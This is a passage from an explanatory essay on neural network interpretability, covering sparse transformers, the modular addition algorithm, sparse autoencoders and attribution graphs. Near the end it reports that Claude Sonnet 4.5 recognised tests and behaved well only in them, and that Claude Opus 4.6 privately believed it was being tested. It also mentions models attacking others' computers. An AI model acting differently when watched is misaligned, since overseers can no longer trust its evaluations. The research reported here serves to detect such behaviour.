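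The different histories of the two networks may explain the contrast. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes usually affected both halves. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and reusing one half for the other did nothing to reduce the error. The difference between evolution and gradient descent matters less than it seems. In an earlier experiment cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's kind of evolutionary algorithm without people, with Picbreeder's pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kashtan and Alon also found that evolution produces tangled networks when it pursues a single fixed goal.

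### Whether the skull is a special case

One objection is that people chose which Picbreeder pictures to breed. They tend to like symmetry, and they kept breeding pictures whose offspring interested them. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, accept that Picbreeder therefore favoured networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. This comes close to selecting for networks that people can understand. The bred skull is therefore poor evidence about natural selection, which was not guided by human preferences. It is still evidence that the pressures on a search can greatly change the structure of the networks it produces.

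*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human visitors. The models were given no target, and they bred some recognisable pictures, including a car. But their collection was less diverse and evocative than the human one, and its pictures tended to change less from one published picture to the next. Even if the networks the models bred turned out to be as orderly as the human-bred ones, this would weaken the objection only slightly, because the models learned from human pictures and text and may share human tastes.

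Alternatively, the trained network may be orderly, but the researchers looked at it in the wrong way. Its features might correspond to combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at such combinations and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised. They had illustrated only a selection of their single-weight experiments, so they also published all of them.

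The study's small scale is a more serious limitation. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth, each with its own small network. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might learn their symmetry once and reuse it, because that would be more efficient. The researchers raise this possibility but leave it open.

In later experiments, gradient descent produced more orderly networks under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but randomized its other weights. Gradient descent then found a partly orderly solution with many symmetric features. They also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining after each round. To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly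 and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Up to 28 percent of the weights passed this test, compared with none when standard methods had removed the same number of weights. The number of layers also had to be right for the picture. The score is crude because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether the difference in structure has practical effects. They used a simple example, the function *y* = |*x*|, which a network can represent as

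*y* = *k* × [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]

with *k* = 1. Changing *k* changes the slope on both sides, so the function stays symmetric. A network trained from scratch usually has no such shared weight. The researchers trained both kinds of network on positive values of *x* only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this many times. The networks built by hand around the shared weight kept the correct answers for negative values much better. Picbreeder networks had the same advantage over trained ones when the researchers retrained them on part of a picture. Even the unified networks lost their structure if the new slope was too different from the old one.

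In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues train a network alongside a second one that learns to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity. Gradient descent trains the first network both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct, which rewards regular patterns. A network trained this way drew a Picbreeder butterfly using visibly more regular features than one trained without the second network. On division in modular arithmetic, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, the method cut the training needed to solve new ones more than tenfold compared with a network that already had a standard penalty on large weights. If these results hold for larger networks, orderly structure may require neither human breeders nor an evolutionary algorithm.

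### Language models with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a similar idea to small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training continued, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They aimed to leave each neuron with few connections and so discourage superposition, in which many features are thought to overlap in fewer neurons.

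The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense one that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that marks the position of any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

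Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text:

depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of words and symbols so far)

Two brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but two among 50 give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close the outer list if the list was long. The model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Such a successful prediction would receive Lindsay's highest grade, and it suggests that the circuit reflects what the whole model does. However, Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each circuit took them about a day.

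Making a model of a fixed size sparser simplified its structure but made it worse at predicting code. Larger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense one of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as unsolved.

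A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it casts doubt on the method used to find them. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit than in the full model. The replication set the unused parts to zero instead of fixing them at their averages, which may have made these problems worse. These are problems with the method for extracting circuits, and they do not settle whether sparse training itself makes a model clearer.

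Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired most of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired little. About 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training thus raised the share of weights with a short explanation of this kind, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had none.

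Making only part of a model sparse may take less compute than making all of it sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to remove most of the links through which an already trained model passes information between words. The model predicts text as well as before, and the circuits for particular tasks become orders of magnitude smaller. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two. By changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, they could make the dense model choose the other type, though they call these results preliminary.

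The argument from biology therefore needs to specify the pressures on a search as well as the absence of a designer. Nobody designed the modular networks in Clune's experiment or selected them for being understandable, yet some of them computed the two halves of the task in separate places. Ordinary training resembles the searches that produced tangled networks, because it pursues a fixed objective and penalizes connections little or not at all. This gives some support to the expectation that today's networks will be opaque, but their opacity would result from how developers train them, which developers could change. Such a change did not reduce performance on the eight-pixel task, but it required at least a hundred times as much computation for Gao's language models.

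## A small trained network that was fully reverse engineered

Dense networks trained in the ordinary way can also have a clear structure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the weights of a small transformer that had learned a kind of addition to work out its algorithm. Their work remains the clearest case of researchers explaining a trained network from its weights.

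### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so the numbers run from 0 to 112, and adding 55 and 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

The network received the two numbers *a* and *b* as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their size or order. Its attention layer mixed information from the two inputs, in proportions that depended on the inputs, and passed the result to a layer of 512 neurons. The network then scored each of the 113 possible answers and chose the one with the highest score. It had about 226,000 weights.

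The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but kept failing on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes, it fairly suddenly began getting nearly all of those right too. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a change from rote memorization to principled understanding.

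### The algorithm

The trained network represents each number *n* by the values cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. This places *n* at position *kn* on a circle with 113 positions. At frequency 14, for example, 55 goes to position 92, because 14 × 55 = 770, which leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 113. Similarly, 71 goes to position 90.

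The network then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

In the example, the first line gives 0.39 × 0.29 − (−0.92) × (−0.96) ≈ −0.77. This is the cosine for position 69, where 92 + 90 lands after wrapping around. The right answer, 13, is also at position 69.

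Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by adding up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score of *c* = sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. A single frequency would not be reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 5 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies, which give these scores for 55 + 71:

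| Candidate *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but the principle is the same.

### Reading, replacing and removing

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to a significant degree, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Random weights would be very unlikely to show this pattern.

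They then compared the formula with the network's scores for all of the more than 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. With one adjustable constant for each frequency, the formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unfamiliar pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5 percent was therefore mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple expressions in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not affect accuracy.

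Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network significantly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent. In four more networks trained from different random weights, removing the main frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. These are lesion experiments, like the ones that revealed little about the 6502, but they worked much better because the researchers removed frequencies, each spread over many neurons, and already had a formula that predicted what should happen.

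The formula also let them see what happened before the network's sudden improvement. In copies saved during training, the five frequencies grew steadily from about pass 1,400, long before the network did well on new pairs, so testing its answers alone would not have revealed the change. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme example from networks without attention, which scored 0.4 percent because their training data contained so many wrong answers. The researchers read the positions of the waves from these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8 percent.

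The tidy algorithm depended on weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights during training, as well as on the reward for correct answers. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, the random starting weights determine which one dominates, and weight decay later removes what is left of the others. This would explain why each training run ends with a different set of frequencies.

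### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same task may differ in more than their frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and reported that many used another algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock, because it adds angles, and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. This midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The scores at each frequency become

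|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a network whose attention always gave the two inputs equal weight. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75 percent. Networks changed from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the layers. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the researchers left the rest for later study.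 As with the crab's stomach rhythm, an explanation of one working system did not necessarily apply to another.

Later researchers disputed how different the two algorithms are. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the complete scores of a supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. The network's neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which makes up for the Pizza algorithm's trouble with opposite numbers.

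Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They grouped neurons by frequency in hundreds of trained networks and found that both kinds of transformer form nearly the same pattern, the midpoints of the Pizza. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as an example of the Clock.

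*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, proposes a scheme that covers all these networks. Each neuron responds when the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, and the network picks the answer that fits all the sets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about whole numbers, works similarly. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the network's sets have blurred edges. The scheme predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this experimentally.

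Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an explanation should include, since two networks can carry out the same scheme differently. Nanda's formula for the final scores remains a good approximation either way. But researchers who could read every weight of a tiny network still disagreed about its algorithm almost three years later. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without first writing it down.

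The use of waves itself seems very general. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a few dominant frequencies in a transformer and in two kinds of network without attention, all trained with a modulus of 97. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic structure in a network that does the sums with images.

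### From explanations to proofs

A formula can fit a network's answers well and still be wrong about how the network produces them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, using an explanation of how the network works to prove its minimum accuracy. Running the network on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but this requires no understanding and soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A good explanation lets a shorter proof cover many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must be based on the worst case.

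Researchers studied 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and used an explanation of how the networks work to prove minimum levels of accuracy. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever gets the most. Checking all 17 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95 percent. One that relied on the whole explanation took about 2 million but guaranteed only 70 percent. Among some proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the explanation described more exactly.

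The main obstacle was small deviations that the explanation did not cover. In the real networks they largely cancelled out, but a proof must allow for them all adding up. Simplifying several parts of a network separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron in a Pizza network in effect contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and that together these approximate the area under a curve. That area is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the quantity the network needs. From this they proved that the relative error is at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. The actual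 error was 3 to 5 percent, and they attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks had learned to take two shuffles of five objects and output the single shuffle with the same effect. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. One explanation concerned sets of shuffles that a neuron treats alike, but the best proof Wu and colleagues could build from it did not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any network. Their own explanation combined elements of both. Proofs based on it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of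 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

For about half of the networks, however, even proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed nothing. The researchers looked inside these networks and found that many did not work as described, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding. Experiments that alter parts of a network had been less informative. They had seemed to support the earlier explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation could not be true.

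A strong guarantee that takes little computation to establish is very good evidence for an explanation, but a weak guarantee does not refute one, since somebody may find a better proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade an explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

### Why larger networks may be harder

Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what their network was supposed to compute and could check its answer to every possible input. Researchers can do neither for a chatbot, because nobody has a definition of good conversation precise enough to calculate the right reply, and nobody could list every prompt.

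They could also recognise the algorithm because mathematicians had worked out the relevant trigonometry long ago, just as the netlist program could recognise an adder because its library contained one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to tasks such as combining shuffles, notes that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) expects other modular operations to be difficult to analyse exactly, because some have no known algorithm of this kind. A language model may use many methods that no mathematician has described.

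Size is also a problem, because GPT-3 has over 700,000 times as many weights as the modular addition network, and larger models use many circuits at once. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that researchers would need to automate it for larger models. The small unexplained deviations that troubled Gross and colleagues would also have more chances to build up in models with more layers.

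Even networks trained on modular addition are not fully understood. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the input numbers use every available frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. With a second layer or a trainable representation, the networks use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to produce this change but do not know why it happens.

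## Large language models with every weight available

Researchers studying the internals of a large language model must first find out what its parts represent, because they have no known formula to look for, unlike in the case of modular addition.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each of its many layers has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at a single token with a set of neurons. Both parts add their results to each token's residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

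### Sparse autoencoders

An obvious first step is to look at the texts that most activate each neuron. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the poor results of this method in 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

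The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three things. It can give each one a pair of activity levels:

apple = (1, 0)  boat = (−½, √3/2)  cat = (−½, −√3/2)

Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. To check for an apple, a later neuron multiplies each of the two activity levels by the matching number in apple's pair and adds the results. An apple gives 1, while a boat or a cat gives −½, which the neuron can treat as zero. This works well as long as the three rarely occur together. When a boat and a cat occur together, each registers at only half strength. The first neuron responds to all three, so anyone who studied it alone would find it baffling, even though the arrows are evenly spaced.

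A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such arrows. It takes the activity *x* at one point in the language model, turns it into a much longer list of features *h*, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*h* = *f*(*Ax* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Bh* + *c*

Here *f* sets negative numbers to zero, and training chooses the numbers in *A*, *B*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*h*₁| + |*h*₂| + …)

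The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The other term penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

The rebuilt activity *x̂* never exactly matches the original *x*, and the errors matter more than they seem to. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing *x* with *x̂* at a single layer, using one of the best autoencoders of the time, usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make this worse. Neel Nanda, who had led the analysis of the modular addition network, replied that this seemed true to him, but that it is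 hard to convert the errors into an amount of computation accurately.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features. An autoencoder rebuilds the signals it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the inputs to the MLP layers and learns to produce their outputs, so its features can take the place of the neurons.

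The researchers traced each answer in four steps:

1. They ran the original model on a prompt and recorded its internal activity.
2. They replaced the MLP neurons with the transcoder's features. They kept the original attention patterns and added corrections, called error nodes, wherever the replacement differed from the original.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later one. With attention and corrections held fixed, each contribution is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed weight.
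4. They removed the features and links that contributed little to the answer, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. For example, the researchers asked the model to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, an intermediate step that a memorised answer would not need. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

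A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model answered with another state's capital. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give an answer that was not a capital. They then traced a similar prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they activated these in place of the Texas features, the model completed the Dallas sentence with "Sacramento".

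For this one prompt, the explanation nearly meets Gurushankar and Grover's definition of reverse engineering, because a short summary was enough to find a small change that produced a chosen answer. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But their method held part of the network at values that followed from the graph, so certain features there were bound to change as predicted. They therefore put most trust in changes to the model's final answer, which the method did not guarantee.

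Tracing can also correct a researcher's expectations. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and altering them at that point changed the last word. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, and the graphs alone cannot show which.

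Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They published the successes, which they describe as a biased sample, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also took attention patterns as given, so it could show what information attention had moved but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added a way to explain these patterns in terms of features.

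### Self-repair

Removing a component from a language model can lead researchers to underestimate its contribution, because later parts of the model often make up for the loss. They call this self-repair or the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Related genes can similarly take over from a disabled one.

Suppose one component normally adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer and a later component adds 0.5. When a researcher silences the first component, the later one adds 1.9 instead. The total drops from 2.5 to 1.9, so the researcher would estimate the silenced component's contribution at 0.6, less than a third of the 2.0 it normally adds.

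With access to every signal, the researcher can repeat the experiment while holding the later component at its usual 0.5. The score then falls by the full 2.0. Both measurements are correct: the component contributes 2.0 in the intact model, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. Explaining an ordinary answer requires the larger number, while someone trying to remove a dangerous ability needs the smaller one, which may show that silencing one component is not enough.

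A researcher can easily hold one backup fixed if they know where it is, but a large model may have many, and each may become active only on certain prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Two researchers could then find different pathways that each pass their finder's tests, although neither researcher would have the whole explanation.

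### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by progress in the field, including its own. It cited superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, which kept it from getting clean information from experiments. Models had also become harder to study because they now use tools and hold long conversations, so a single behaviour may depend on thousands of steps instead of one prediction. The team saw no sign that networks built to be interpretable, such as weight-sparse transformers, would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

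The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and regretted measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

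The team now judges its methods by whether they help with a specific task, and tries the simplest method before anything elaborate. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers at Anthropic compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction *v* associated with being tested, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

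*x* ← *x* − *kv*

With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one. The researchers had a very incomplete account of how the model recognises a test, but the experiment gave them a better estimate of how it would behave when it did not suspect it was being tested.

Anthropic's team, which made the attribution graphs, also shifted its priorities during 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding a network by breaking it down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only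 the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

The team still studies how models work, but at several levels of detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its newer tools, which turns internal activity directly into text. The researchers train one copy of the language model under study to describe a list of activity levels in words, and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards a closer match between the rebuilt list and the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying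 so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

This checking matters because training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or easy to understand. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a good one reports what information the activity contains, not how the model computed that information.

The two laboratories' experience strongly supports the claim that large networks are slow and expensive to understand, but their changes of direction do not show that nobody will ever understand them. Both laboratories changed direction partly because of urgency. Google DeepMind's team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. It does not rule out complete reverse engineering given more time and money, and does not want everyone else to stop trying.

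### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. He helped produce the original evidence for superposition but now thinks it was misread. His essay's central claim, which he presents as a working hypothesis, is that a network's own neurons are already its understandable parts, so researchers do not need a second network to untangle them.

The neurons in question can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In many current language models, each one multiplies two numbers that it calculates from its input *x*:

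activity = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is close to zero when *z* is very negative, so the part with *g* acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the part with *u* determines the sign. Cammarata calls the positive and negative ends of this range poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models.

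Cammarata's reinterpretation begins with InceptionV1, the vision network in which much of this research started. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, which looked like superposition. Cammarata now blames design flaws that overloaded the network's later layers, along with weak tools for displaying what neurons respond to. He finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but includes design improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, rather than the mixtures of unrelated features he would expect if networks overlapped features whenever they ran short of neurons. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons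 for many kinds of car.

Cammarata also disputes the best-known circuit. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature in a vision network that seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this for a compact way of storing the feature, which later neurons would read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing anything there. He knows of no other published circuit that might show this kind of storage.

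For most of the neurons that still seem to have several functions, he proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated, but its history shows how they are connected. Biologists explain the odd arrangements in Jacob's examples in a similar way, and both kinds of explanation carry the same risk. A clever investigator can invent a history that connects almost any two things, so tracking a neuron's development through saved copies of the network is much better evidence than a plausible story.

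As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, it could give each feature its own direction, with no overlap between them, but with directions that do not line up with single neurons. Features could also overlap elsewhere in the model even if each neuron responded to only one feature. All the neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so those outputs must overlap there whatever each neuron does.

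Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons, without building a replacement model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on when the neuron is active did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of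 the cases they sampled.

The 2023 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable because the researchers studied different models and used different standards. Cammarata treats his percentages as a rough guide and acknowledges that they depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Still, they suggest that some of the apparent disorder came from the researchers' tools, as some did when neuroscientists' methods failed on the microprocessor.

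### What a neuron's description can predict

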